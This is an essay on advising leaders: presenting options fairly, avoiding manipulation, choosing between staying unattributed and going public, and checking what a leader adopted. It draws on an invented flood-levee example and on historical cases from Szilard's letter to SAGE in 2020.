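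Offering a leader several options is suitable when the decision depends on how much risk to accept or who should pay. A hydrologist can work out how much flood risk each version of a levee would leave, but she has no special authority to say whether the larger one is worth another $7 million, which the county could spend on clinics. If she presents only the larger one, she makes that choice for the leader.

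An adviser who offers options may lose the larger project, as the previous example showed, but the result may still be less flooding on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the executive has a 50% chance of approving the full levee if she proposes it alone, and otherwise does nothing. The full levee cuts the yearly risk by 3.5 percentage points, so the expected reduction is 1.75 points. If she offers both versions, he has a 35% chance of choosing the full levee, a 45% chance of choosing the lowest stretch, which cuts the risk by 2 points, and a 20% chance of doing nothing. The expected reduction is then about 2.1 points. If the chance of choosing the lowest stretch stays at 45%, proposing the full levee alone would reduce the risk more only if offering both lowered the full levee's chance to below about 24%.

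An option paper for the executive can be short. It should start with the decision he has to make and the deadline. Then it should describe each option, including leaving the levee alone, in the same terms: what it costs to build and maintain, what risk remains, who loses and how hard it would be to reverse. This stops the writer from discussing the cost of one option and only the benefits of another.

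For a levee, a 4% yearly chance of flooding is the same risk as a 71% chance over thirty years, but the second sounds much more urgent. The adviser should give both the yearly and thirty-year figures for every option.

The paper should still contain a recommendation. An expert who lists three options without choosing one leaves the hardest part to the person who knows least about rivers, and if the choice turns out badly, the expert can say she never advised it. The hydrologist can write that she would raise the whole levee, give her reasons, and add what would change her mind, such as a new survey showing that the river bed has dropped. The executive can then choose the cheaper version because money is short, without pretending that the hydrologist's flood model is wrong.

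Adding options helps only up to a point. Two levee heights and a wider channel give the leader different choices, but adding six more heights at ten-centimetre intervals would give him more to read without adding much choice. The adviser can put the extra heights in an appendix.

### Leaving the leader something to change

The hydrologist can also leave parts of the plan open. The executive may know better which neighbourhood to start in, whether to put a footpath along the top, and what to call the project. If she asks him about these before she finishes the paper, he can improve it, and she avoids spending a week on details he would have changed anyway.

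Schuman and René Mayer both added to the Schuman Declaration without weakening it, while Monnet kept the words that made the High Authority's decisions binding. Schuman had already agreed to the plan when he wrote his paragraph, so the chance to amend it can't have persuaded him, but it let him introduce the proposal in words he had chosen.

The hydrologist should already have listed in her paper the cuts that would ruin the levee plan. If the executive wants to make one of them anyway, she should ask what problem he is trying to solve. He may have a better way of saving the money. A leader's changes are sometimes improvements, and an adviser who treats them all as concessions made to win his support will miss the good ones.

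This approach takes time, and some leaders don't want to be involved. An executive with only twenty minutes may prefer a complete plan he can sign. The adviser can ask him which he wants.

### Where presentation becomes manipulation

These methods are all attempts to influence the leader, which is part of an adviser's job. They become manipulation when they work by giving him a false picture of his choices or of what the adviser thinks. She can check by asking whether a method would still work if she explained it to him. She could safely tell him, "I wanted you to see this before the meeting," but saying "I added the third option because I knew you'd hate it" would defeat the purpose of adding it.

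Advisers have long rigged the options they present. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, described in his memoirs how officials would offer a president several options, with the only real one in the middle. He joked that the classic case would be a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. The hydrologist could similarly list a $60 million channel with new bridges that nobody has asked for. The $11 million levee would then look modest, and the executive would think he had struck a sensible balance.

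An adviser can also describe a genuine option unfairly. If the county engineer favours a wider channel, the hydrologist could ask him to write that part of the paper, or at least show him her version. She should also be willing to carry out any option she lists. If one would be illegal or certain to fail, she can explain in a sentence why she ruled it out.

Asking the leader where work should start gives him a real contribution to make, and the adviser doesn't have to hide anything. Research on unconscious plagiarism suggests a subtler trick: leaving an obvious mistake in the proposal so that he can correct it and feel that the plan is his. This fails the check because it depends on his believing that the mistake was real. He might also miss the mistake, leaving the county with a flawed levee.

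An adviser can also mislead a leader with questions. "Could we raise the levee by a metre?" is a polite proposal, and most executives will recognise it as one. But it would be dishonest for her to pretend she had no opinion, or to ask him a series of leading questions while withholding the one fact that would change his conclusion. It would also be dishonest to begin with "as you were saying last week" when he said nothing of the kind. If he later remembers the levee as his own idea, she needn't correct him in public, but she shouldn't encourage the false memory, and she should keep the dated memo on file.

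Advisers who rig the choice a little because lives are at stake and the leader is vain may keep the leader from catching their mistakes. The hydrologist may be wrong about the levee, and the executive is one of the few people who could notice. He might know that the state is about to build a reservoir upstream. If she has arranged the paper so that he never seriously considers waiting, he has no reason to mention the reservoir, and the county may spend $11 million on a levee it no longer needs.

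## Staying unattributed, and what happens to advisers who become visible

If the executive decides to raise the levee, a reporter may well ask him whose idea it was. He can answer truthfully without naming the hydrologist only if nobody else has already named her. An adviser who wants to stay unattributed therefore has to choose before the announcement who signs the paper, who takes it to the leader and who talks to the press.

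The most common way for advisers to stay unattributed is to write under someone else's name. A hydrologist might draft the executive's speech, or a memo that goes out under the public works director's name. She then has no control over the text. The director may cut her warning about maintenance, and she can't object in public without revealing that she wrote the original.

A trusted aide can bring a proposal to the leader at a good moment, as Clappier did for Monnet. But the aide also decides how much of it to repeat, and the adviser hears the leader's questions second-hand, if at all. When the aide leaves, the adviser may have to start again with someone who has never heard of her.

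Refusing interviews does an adviser little harm while nobody is interested in her. Once reporters are interested, they will write about her anyway and get their information from her rivals.

### Szilard and the letter Einstein signed

An adviser can also ask a better-known person to present the idea. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, believed uranium and graphite could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He had no job because his three months as a guest at Columbia University had ended. The US Navy had listened to his colleague Enrico Fermi that spring and done nothing. When Szilard approached the navy himself in July, one of its advisers replied that it had almost no way of paying for such research.

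Szilard first wanted to warn Belgium, which controlled the uranium mines in the Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so Szilard and another physicist, Eugene Wigner, drove to Long Island to find him. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he quickly saw the implications and agreed to help. Then Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt, advised Szilard to skip the government departments and go to the White House. Sachs promised to deliver a letter himself if Einstein wrote one.

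In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he sent Einstein a long and a short draft of a letter about uranium because nobody knew how much a president would read. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August. The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011) says Einstein was chosen because he was famous for his expertise and already knew the Roosevelts.

Szilard needed Einstein's reputation, but he didn't hide his own involvement from Roosevelt. The letter mentioned Szilard's work with Fermi in its first sentence, and he sent a memorandum under his own name with it. Einstein had discussed the contents and chosen between the drafts, so his signature was an honest endorsement even though Szilard had written much of the text.

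The arrangement made Szilard dependent on Sachs, who couldn't get a meeting with Roosevelt after war broke out in September. By October, Szilard and his friends had agreed to give Sachs two more weeks before trying someone else. Sachs finally saw Roosevelt on 11 October. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), he gave his own summary instead of presenting the letter, beginning with nuclear power and medicine and leaving bombs until later. Sachs thought no scientist could have sold the idea to Roosevelt. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about money, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning.

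Roosevelt set up a committee, which met on 21 October 1939. Szilard asked it for about $2,000 to buy graphite, and perhaps $6,000 in all. An army colonel told the scientists at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied politely that, if so, somebody might take another look at the army's budget, and the colonel said they could have their $2,000. The committee promised $6,000, which arrived the following spring. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and that spring.

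In February 1940 Szilard decided to go on record with a paper on how to set up a chain reaction. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to delay publication. Einstein then told Sachs that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. Sachs passed this on to Roosevelt, and the committee met again in April. The threat to publish probably helped, although a Columbia dean had also interested an admiral in the subject by then.

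Einstein's name didn't give Szilard lasting standing with officials either. In June 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved a technical group that included Szilard and Fermi because neither was an American citizen. He feared that if the project failed, Congress would ask why the government had spent so much on foreigners' advice. Szilard says this stopped the uranium work for six months. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* dates Roosevelt's next big step to 9 October 1941, when his science adviser Vannevar Bush brought him encouraging British findings. The letter had got uranium a hearing two years earlier, but nothing like the money a bomb would need.

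In the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Szilard had begun to doubt that the bomb was needed. He and Einstein tried to arrange another meeting with Roosevelt. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* reports that Roosevelt died first, and that his successor, Harry Truman, sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan did not reach Truman before Hiroshima.

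Accounts still differ on who wrote the 1939 letter. Szilard said he drafted it, while the Department of Energy says Einstein drafted it with Szilard's help. Not Even Past, a history website, attributes it to many people and mentions a version that Szilard composed in the bath. Szilard might have got even less credit if he had not talked about it afterwards.

### The "passion for anonymity"

The Brownlow Committee had already tried to make staying in the background part of an adviser's job. Its *Report of the President's Committee on Administrative Management* (January 1937) told Roosevelt that his staff was far too small and proposed a few assistants with "high competence, great physical vigor, and a passion for anonymity". Louis Brownlow, the chairman, later said he got the last phrase from Tom Jones, who had worked in the British cabinet secretariat, so it probably drew in part on the public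 service bargain.

The committee wanted the president to control and be accountable for the more than one hundred agencies that supposedly reported to him. His assistants would gather information before he made a decision and then tell the departments what he had decided, but they would not "attempt to exercise power on their own account". These assistants are closer to messengers than to Monnet, who arrived with his own plan.

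Anonymity alone would not have achieved what the committee wanted, because an unknown aide who gives orders in the president's name is harder for Congress or the press to catch than a famous one. Aides also had to refrain from giving such orders, which is much harder to check than whether they stay anonymous.

Congress rejected the Brownlow Committee's reorganisation plan but passed a weaker law in 1939, which gave Roosevelt six such assistants. The president's staff has grown enormously since then. In his introduction to the committee's report, Jeremy Bailey remarks that the staff now includes people who "sometimes have their own ambitions". A White House job can lead to a book contract, a television career or an election campaign, all of which are easier for an adviser people have heard of.

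### Legal protection for internal advice

American presidents can claim executive privilege over conversations with their advisers. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court accepted the main argument for this privilege, that people who expect publicity may temper their candour with "a concern for appearances and for their own interests". It still ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 also lets a president keep confidential advice closed to public requests for up to twelve years after leaving office.

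For ordinary departments, the main protection is Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets an agency withhold internal memos that staff wrote to help it reach a decision. The agency generally must still release any facts it can separate from the advice, and after 25 years it can no longer use this protection. It may also lose the protection if it expressly adopts a memo as the explanation for its policy, so advisers are more likely to see their reasoning published when the agency accepts all of it. Outside experts who sit on federal advisory committees have less privacy, because a 1972 law generally requires these committees to meet in public.

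Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information about how ministers and officials develop policy. Another exemption covers material whose release would be likely to inhibit frank advice. For government departments, neither applies if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy. Once ministers have decided, they can't use the policy exemption to withhold the statistics that informed the decision.

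These protections belong to the government rather than the adviser, so a minister who wants to share the blame for a failed policy can publish the memo that recommended it. Courts and inquiries can demand documents, and colleagues can leak them. A county hydrologist comes under state law, and states differ a good deal in how much internal advice they protect. She should write each memo so that she could defend it if a newspaper published it under her name.

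### Why public recommendations can make experts cautious

The Supreme Court assumed that publicity makes advisers less candid. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) and *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025), two economics papers, model one way this could happen. In both, an expert has private information about whether a risky course would succeed, and recommends either that course or a safe one. Onlookers see her recommendation and, if the leader tries the risky course, whether it works. They learn nothing about her from the result of the safe course.

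She recommends the risky course only if its chance of success is above some cutoff. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's version, an expert who cares only about her reputation sets this cutoff by comparing what a failure would cost her with what a success would gain her:

cutoff = loss from failure ÷ (loss from failure + gain from success)

Suppose a newly hired hydrologist would gain 20 points of reputation if a new type of flood barrier she recommended worked and lose 10 if it failed. Recommending it helps her reputation on average only if its chance of working is above 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%. A famous colleague has less to gain and more to lose, say 5 points against 20, so his cutoff is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%. If both think the barrier has a 60% chance of working, she recommends it and he doesn't.

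The result depends on the assumption that failure becomes more damaging, relative to the benefit of success, as an expert's reputation grows. Lukyanov and Vlasova say the relation can reverse when this doesn't hold. They also suggest that eminent experts are cautious because leaders follow their advice more often, which makes their failures more visible. But in their equations, the chance of being followed multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it doesn't affect the cutoff.

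Lukyanov and colleagues illustrate how this caution makes an expert less useful to the leader, using an example in which half of the possible risky courses would succeed. If an able expert recommends the risky course half the time, she is right in about 69% of those recommendations and catches about 69% of the courses that would have worked. If she recommends it only a fifth of the time, her record looks better because she is right in about 82% of those recommendations, but she misses two-thirds of the courses that would have worked.

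Both papers suggest giving the expert a bonus only if the risky course succeeds. If the famous hydrologist valued this bonus as much as 15 points of reputation, his cutoff would fall from 80% to 50%.

Neither paper compares public with private advice. It seems to follow that an expert whom outsiders can't connect with a recommendation has less reason to avoid risk for the sake of appearances. But the executive still knows what she told him, so her reputation with him is at stake either way. Secrecy could also make a careless adviser more reckless, since she would escape public blame.

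Both papers are pure theory, and their assumption of a safe choice whose result reveals nothing fits levees badly. If a hydrologist recommends leaving a levee alone, the next flood may show that the hydrologist was wrong.

### House and Wilson

Edward House, a rich Texan, was Woodrow Wilson's closest adviser for most of his presidency. He turned down a cabinet post and avoided publicity, which made reporters curious. By 1913 *Collier's* was describing him as the president's silent partner, and an admiring biography came out in 1918, but Wilson went on relying on him.

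Wilson and House fell out during the Paris peace conference of 1919, where House was an official American delegate. Wilson went home for a month in February and left House to negotiate in his place. In April the British journalist Wickham Steed praised House in the Paris edition of the *Daily Mail*, at Wilson's expense. Edith Wilson, the president's wife, later wrote that she confronted House with the article. The two men last met on 28 June. House recorded in his diary that he urged Wilson to be conciliatory towards the Senate, and that Wilson answered that he had never got anything worthwhile without fighting for it.

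Steed's article is good evidence that House was getting credit, but much of the evidence that this hurt him comes from Edith Wilson, who disliked him and published her memoir twenty years later. She also reports that when Wilson returned to France in March, he complained that House had given away everything he had won. If that is right, the two men already disagreed over policy before the article appeared.

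Wilson's health may also explain his break with House. He fell seriously ill in April and had a severe stroke in October, after which his wife controlled what reached him. In November House wrote to suggest a way of getting the treaty through the Senate and got no answer, but Wilson may not have seen the letters. The disagreement over concessions seems to explain the break better than publicity does, since House had been getting publicity for six years.

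### Kissinger and Nixon

Richard Nixon cared who got the credit for his foreign policy. On 15 July 1971 he announced that Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had secretly visited Beijing to arrange a presidential trip. Four days later he sent Kissinger a memo listing which of Nixon's qualities to mention to reporters, including strength of conviction and coolness in a crisis.

Kissinger became a celebrity. In an interview published in November 1972, he told the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci that Americans liked him because he acted alone, like a cowboy riding ahead of the wagon train. *Time* then named Nixon and Kissinger joint Men of the Year. Kissinger says in his memoirs that he begged the editor to leave him out, and that the editor threatened to name him alone.

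On 30 December a *New York Times* column suggested that Kissinger had opposed the bombing of North Vietnam that month. Charles Colson, a White House aide, later recalled that Nixon was furious and ordered him to tell Kissinger to talk to nobody.

Nixon had reasons besides vanity to be angry. Kissinger had announced in October that peace was at hand, but the talks then broke down. Any president might object to an adviser who seemed to be distancing himself from a bombing campaign during or just after it. Colson's account, unlike the July 1971 memo, is a recollection.

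Advisers can keep their influence after becoming visible. Kissinger's fame annoyed Nixon when Nixon was strong, but in August 1973 Nixon nominated him as secretary of state and let him keep his White House post as well. By then the Watergate scandal had driven out Nixon's two most powerful aides and was threatening Nixon himself. Kissinger's fame had become useful because he was one of the few people in the administration whom much of the press still admired.

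### Bannon and Trump

The evidence of resentment is clearest for Steve Bannon, because Donald Trump expressed it publicly at the time. Bannon ran the last months of Trump's 2016 campaign and became White House chief strategist. In early February 2017, *Time* put him on its cover as "The Great Manipulator", and *Saturday Night Live* portrayed him as the real president. On 6 February, Trump tweeted, "I call my own shots". In April, he told the *New York Post* that Bannon had joined the campaign very late, and added, "I'm my own strategist".

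Bannon lost his seat on the National Security Council's main committee that April. A book by the journalist Joshua Green then gave him a large share of the credit for Trump's victory. Bannon left the White House on 18 August.

Bannon had also been feuding with Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser. John Kelly, who became chief of staff at the end of July, was trying to impose order on the staff. After a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville turned deadly on 12 August, Trump came under pressure to dismiss Bannon. Four days later the *American Prospect* published a conversation in which Bannon mocked colleagues and contradicted Trump's threats against North Korea.

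Reince Priebus, Kelly's predecessor, lost his job three weeks before Bannon did, though few people ever took Priebus for the real president. So many aides left in the first year that Bannon might not have lasted even if *Time* had ignored him. But Trump's words make it likely that the attention weakened Bannon, particularly since Trump first complained about it while Bannon was still near the height of his influence.

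Steve Bannon left the White House in August 2017, but Trump didn't break with him completely until January 2018, after a book quoted Bannon insulting Trump's family. Trump pardoned him three years later.

House, Kissinger and Bannon all attracted stories suggesting that the adviser, rather than the president, was in charge. A hydrologist who explains river levels on local television gets a different kind of publicity, which may do her no harm.

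### Truman and the Marshall Plan

Truman let his secretary of state, George Marshall, have the credit for the American aid programme that helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War. Truman's aide Clark Clifford wanted it to carry the president's name. The Republicans had won both houses of Congress in 1946, and in George Washington University's *Interview with Clarck Clifford*, Clifford remembers Truman replying that a "Truman product" would lie in Congress for a day or two and then "turn belly up and die". Truman chose Marshall, who had led the army during the war and whom both parties admired. Marshall presented the plan at Harvard on 5 June 1947.

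Clifford tells the same story in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), but he words it differently and dates the Harvard speech a year too late, so the gist is more reliable than the quotations. American Heritage also reports that Truman told an aide the programme would do much better in Congress under Marshall's name, but the aide may have been Clifford, so this may not be independent support.

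The choice suited Truman, who wanted the aid more than the praise and could not easily have both. Republicans could vote for a Marshall Plan without handing him a victory before the 1948 election. Marshall had also said publicly that he would not run for office, so Truman wasn't building up a rival. Marshall did not seek much attention for the plan either. According to *George C. Marshall Proposes the Marshall Plan*, his deputy Dean Acheson wanted a more visible occasion than a graduation ceremony, but Marshall thought a quiet start would give legislators time to get used to the idea.

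Congress approved the aid in April 1948 with support from both parties. The name probably helped, but so did a communist coup in Czechoslovakia that February and the work of Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, and nobody can separate their effects.

Marshall's prestige had a drawback for Truman. When Clifford urged Truman to recognise Israel in May 1948, Marshall told Truman in front of Clifford that he could not vote for him in November if Truman took the advice. Clifford considered this a serious threat, because Truman needed Marshall. Truman recognised Israel anyway, and Marshall did not oppose him publicly.

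Marshall was not the plan's only author. He never claimed to be, and he called it by its official name, the European Recovery Program. Clifford thought Acheson had done most of the thinking, and other officials drafted the speech. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that the historian Benn Steil considers Truman the plan's true godfather. Truman has therefore regained some of the credit, now that it can no longer lose him votes in Congress.

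### Why famous cases can't show how often discretion works

Historians mostly study advice that succeeded, such as Monnet's proposal for what became the Schuman Declaration. This distorts the picture of hidden advisers most, because when their advice fails, there is usually no decision to investigate. Monnet's unanswered letter to Bidault is famous only because another copy of the proposal reached Schuman.

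Discretion can look much more effective than it is if historians discover a larger share of secret successes than of secret failures. Suppose that 1,000 advisers work in secret and another 1,000 in public, and that each has a 10% chance of getting a major proposal adopted. Each group has 100 successes. Historians later discover 20 of the secret successes, but only 5 of the 900 secret failures. Because 20 of the 25 known secret advisers succeeded, someone who counted these cases might conclude that discretion works 80% of the time. For the public advisers, whose failures reporters covered along with their successes, the same person would find a rate close to the true 10%.

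The missing cases could also hide how well discretion works. In this example, 80 secret successes never come to light. If discretion had raised the true number to 300, the extra successes might have stayed hidden too.

It is also hard to judge how much visibility harms advisers. Reporters write about advisers who seem powerful, so an adviser often becomes famous when she has the most influence to lose. If she then breaks bitterly with the leader, people write memoirs and biographies about it. Much less is written about an adviser who appears in the newspapers for eight years and retires on good terms, and she rarely appears in arguments about the dangers of publicity.

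A better test would start from an archive instead of a famous decision. A researcher could take every recommendation that one minister or mayor received over several years, including those that led nowhere, and record whether outsiders knew who made it and whether the leader adopted it. Even then, advisers might have chosen to stay hidden when their proposals were unusually difficult, so the researcher would need to compare similar proposals. The records would also omit spoken advice that nobody wrote down.

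## Checking what the leader adopted and deciding when to go on record

An adviser who is never credited still needs to know whether her advice changed anything, if only to decide whether to change how she gives it. Political scientists have the same difficulty telling whether lobbyists have influenced policy, and an adviser can borrow their methods.

### Looking for influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews the methods researchers use to measure influence. Dür defines a person's influence as their preferences helping to cause the outcome, so agreement between an adviser and a leader doesn't by itself show that the adviser had influence.

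One method, process tracing, follows the drafts and meetings in order. If the figure in the executive's plan was 60 centimetres on Monday, he read the hydrologist's memo on Tuesday, and the figure was a metre on Thursday, she has decent evidence that her memo influenced him. But the state engineer may have telephoned him on Wednesday, or he may have changed his mind after a talk in the car that left no record. Dür warns that researchers who insist on finding every link can mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of influence, so this method tends to underestimate influence.

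Researchers can also trace the process correctly and still disagree about what counts as influence. Dür describes a forum of oil companies that fiercely opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills. The fund was never created, and the forum also got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had influenced only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that gets what it wants could fairly count as highly influential.

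Another method compares the outcome with what the adviser wanted, which works even if everything happened in secret. One version, which Dür takes from a study of 15 European legislative proposals, measures how far the government's first position was from a group's wishes and subtracts how far away the final position was. The table uses invented heights to apply this to a hydrologist who wants the levee raised by a metre.

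| What happened | His first plan | What he would have done without her | Final decision | Score | Her real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She talked him up | 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m | +0.2 | +0.2 m |
| He had wanted a metre all along | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0 | none |
| He planned a metre because he knew she would object to less | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 0 | +0.4 m |
| The finance director wanted to halve it, and she saved part | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.8 m | −0.2 | +0.3 m |

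Judging by the final height alone would give her full marks in the second and third rows, although the executive would have made the same decision without her in the second. Using the score avoids that mistake, but it doesn't capture her influence in the third row and makes her look harmful in the fourth. Nobody can observe what he would have done without her.

Comparing outcomes also depends on knowing what the adviser really wanted. She may have asked for 1.2 metres in the hope of getting 1 metre. A count of successes also ignores how much each one mattered. An adviser who gets two requests out of ten may have got the only two she cared about.

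The easiest method is to ask the people involved. Their answers can reveal influence that left no documents, but the answers are impressions, and many of these people have reasons to distort the truth. Lobbyists exaggerate their success to please their members or play it down to avoid provoking rivals. Dür reports that in European trade policy, campaigning organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the campaigners. A leader who wants credit has a reason to say he thought of the levee himself, and he may believe it. Outsiders can't credit the hydrologist if they have never heard of her.

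Dür recommends combining the methods, because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and comparing outcomes tends to overestimate it. He admits that researchers must then decide what to do when the results conflict. Historians still disagree about how much influence Monnet had, even though they have drafts, outcomes and memoirs to study.

Unlike a historian, an adviser can collect evidence before the decision. Before sending each memo, the hydrologist can note what the executive currently plans and how likely he seems to do what she wants without her advice. Suppose he adopts seven of her next ten recommendations, and she had put the chance at 60% each time. She would have expected him to do six of them anyway, so her best guess is that she changed about one decision. That estimate is very uncertain, because with those odds he would have done seven or more about 38% of the time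 without her advice.

### Announcement, rule, budget and enforcement

Before asking whether she caused a decision, the adviser should find out what the leader decided. The following questions separate a promise from its substance:

- **Announcement:** What did the leader promise, and by when?
- **Rule:** Is the promise in a binding text? Who is exempt, and who can grant exceptions?
- **Budget:** Is there enough money and staff for the whole job, and for how many years?
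- **Enforcement:** Who checks, and what happens to people who don't comply?

Some decisions need only part of this. Closing a riverside road for the night takes an order and a barrier. But a rule that costs other people money usually needs all of it, as in this invented example.

The hydrologist worries that a higher levee will make the land behind it look safe, so more people will build there and more homes will flood if water ever comes over it. She recommends that every new house behind the levee have its ground floor above flood level. The executive likes the idea and announces it in nearly her words. Builders put up 400 houses there the next year.

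| Check | What she recommended | What the county did | Result in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Every new house above flood level | The executive promised this | 400 houses |
| Rule | No exemptions | The council exempted developments of twenty houses or fewer | 120 houses covered |
| Rule | No exceptions | The planning director excused 48 houses for hardship | 72 houses covered |
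| Budget | Two new inspectors | The county gave the work to an inspector who was already busy | 24 houses inspected |
| Enforcement | Nobody moves in until the floor passes | The inspector found ten low floors and wrote to the builders | 3 floors raised |

The ordinance may have persuaded other builders to comply without a visit. But even if every builder it covered had complied, that would account for only 72 of the 400 houses, or 18%. The executive can still say in a speech that the county has ended unsafe building behind the levee, and he may believe it. Everyone involved may have acted in good faith. The councillors wanted to protect small builders, the county's lawyers wanted a hardship clause, and the budget was tight.

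The hydrologist should read the draft ordinance before the council votes, because changing "more than twenty houses" to "every house" will be much harder a year later. She should also put a date in her diary to ask for the inspection figures.

### What giving away the credit costs the adviser

If the hydrologist finds the twenty-house exemption in the draft, she can't object in public without revealing her part, like an adviser who writes under someone else's name. She may also look as if she wants the credit after all. If a reporter had known that she proposed the rule, the reporter could have called her and asked whether the ordinance would work. She can reduce the problem by asking the executive, when she hands over the idea, to let her comment on the final text.

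Advisers who keep losing the credit may stop offering ideas. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Idea Is Mine!*, surveyed staff at a manufacturing company in Shanghai in three rounds, a month apart. Employees first rated how much their leader claimed credit, for instance by using their ideas without acknowledging them. They then rated how angry and unfairly treated they felt. Finally, leaders rated how often each employee made suggestions and how well they worked. The final sample matched 418 employees with 125 leaders.

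Employees whose leaders claimed more credit made fewer suggestions (a correlation of about −0.40) and performed worse at their jobs (−0.32). Multiplying the study's estimates for each step gives an effect on suggestions of about −0.24 through anger and unfairness together, roughly 60% of the first correlation. These are correlations from one company, which the researchers chose after employees said credit claiming was common there.

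The negative correlation could also arise because the leaders themselves rated how often employees made suggestions. A leader who thinks an employee's ideas were his own may sincerely report that she rarely makes suggestions, even if she never stopped making them.

Employees reacted much less when they thought the leader had claimed the credit to protect them, for example from being seen as troublemakers. By the study's estimates, credit claiming had almost no link to a sense of unfairness among employees who held this belief one standard deviation more strongly than average. An adviser who offers the credit willingly may feel even less resentment, since Chen and colleagues studied leaders who took it without consent. But the hydrologist probably had help, and the two junior analysts who built her flood model never agreed to give up credit. They may stop suggesting improvements.

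The hydrologist can still make sure that the people she works with know who did what. UCLA Anderson Review's *Overclaiming credit* describes an experiment in which participants rated people who claimed too much or too little credit for group work as less warm and less competent than those who claimed the right amount. So she may gain nothing among colleagues by denying her part in the plan, and she can name her analysts to the public works director without telling the newspapers.

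### The case for disclosing advice and the case against

The public also has reasons to want to know who advised whom. If the hydrologist's brother owns the only local firm that can raise houses, voters should be able to ask whether that affected her recommendation, which they can't do if they don't know she made one. Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. An engineer at the state university might notice that the flood model uses an old survey of the river bed, but only if the county publishes the model.

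The usual argument for confidentiality is that advisers are more candid in private, which the Supreme Court accepted in Nixon's case. The argument is plausible, and it also suits officials who want to avoid embarrassment. *Opening Doors*, a paper on freedom-of-information laws, observes that when officials can use national security to justify secrecy, they tend to apply that justification as broadly as possible. They could easily do the same with candour.

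Evidence that disclosure laws make officials less candid is thin. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act, came to think the law counterproductive, but *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*, a commentary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, found insufficient evidence for his view. In a paper on such laws, Argenziano and Weeds note that an independent commission reported in 2016 that it had found no evidence that the Act needed radical change. Their paper examines how disclosure affects officials' incentive to gather information before they decide. For example, an executive who expects to have to publish a survey of the levee might prefer not to commission one. Archives would not reveal this effect, because the survey would not exist, and a chilling effect on spoken advice would be about as hard to detect.

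Prat distinguishes between letting people see what an expert did and letting them see the result. In an invented example, a county hires consultants to inspect its levees, four in five of which are sound. Half the consultants are able and always right, and the rest are right 70% of the time. No consultant knows which kind she is.

Suppose people see each consultant's report but never learn whether the levee was sound. If all consultants reported honestly, able ones would raise the alarm on 20% of levees and weak ones on 38%, because weak ones raise false alarms. People would then think a consultant had about a 34% chance of being able if she raised the alarm and 56% if she gave the all-clear. A consultant who cares only about her reputation would therefore give the all-clear whatever she found, even though honest alarms would be right about 59% of the time.

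If every consultant did this, they would be right about 80% of levees instead of 85%, which would lead to worse decisions. Their reports would also all be the same, so people couldn't tell the able consultants from the weak ones. Prat attributes both harms to conformity.

If a later excavation shows whether each levee was sound, the temptation goes away. After a correct report, the chance that the consultant is able rises to about 59%, while a wrong report proves that she is weak, so she does best to report what she found. Prat found that the two kinds of transparency complement each other, and here publishing the report does no harm once people can check it. The temptation also depends on weak consultants raising more alarms than able ones. If half of all levees were unsound, both would raise alarms equally often, and neither report would look better than the other.

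Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, showed that seeing the results of advice can also do harm when some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a levee has a 30% chance of failing, a failure would cost $100 million, and a repair would cost $10 million. The county should repair the levee, because the expected loss from failure is $30 million. But a consultant who wants to be right has reason to call it sound, since she would be right 70% of the time. The county would do better to publish the odds she gave, with the costs of each mistake, and judge her on those.

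### SAGE in 2020

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, gives ministers a consensus view from a changing group of experts. The government had called on it nine times since 2009, according to the Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020). When Covid-19 arrived, SAGE at first did not publish its papers or its members' names. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs that withholding the names protected members' security and kept lobbyists away.

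In April the *Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had been attending meetings. The government replied that he went to understand the scientific debate and occasionally asked questions or offered help. That may have been all he did, but outsiders had no minutes to check.

Ministers meanwhile kept saying they were following the science. Research Professional News' *CSA tells select committee that Sage provides evidence-based advice* reports that Vallance told a parliamentary committee that spring that the government had heard and taken SAGE's advice, though he also said that SAGE offered a small range of options and left the decisions to ministers. The public had little means of checking this adviser's estimate of his own influence. On 19 May, MPs complained that 92 of the 120 papers SAGE had used were still unpublished, according to Research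 Professional News' *Science and Technology Committee inquiry calls for a better distinction*.

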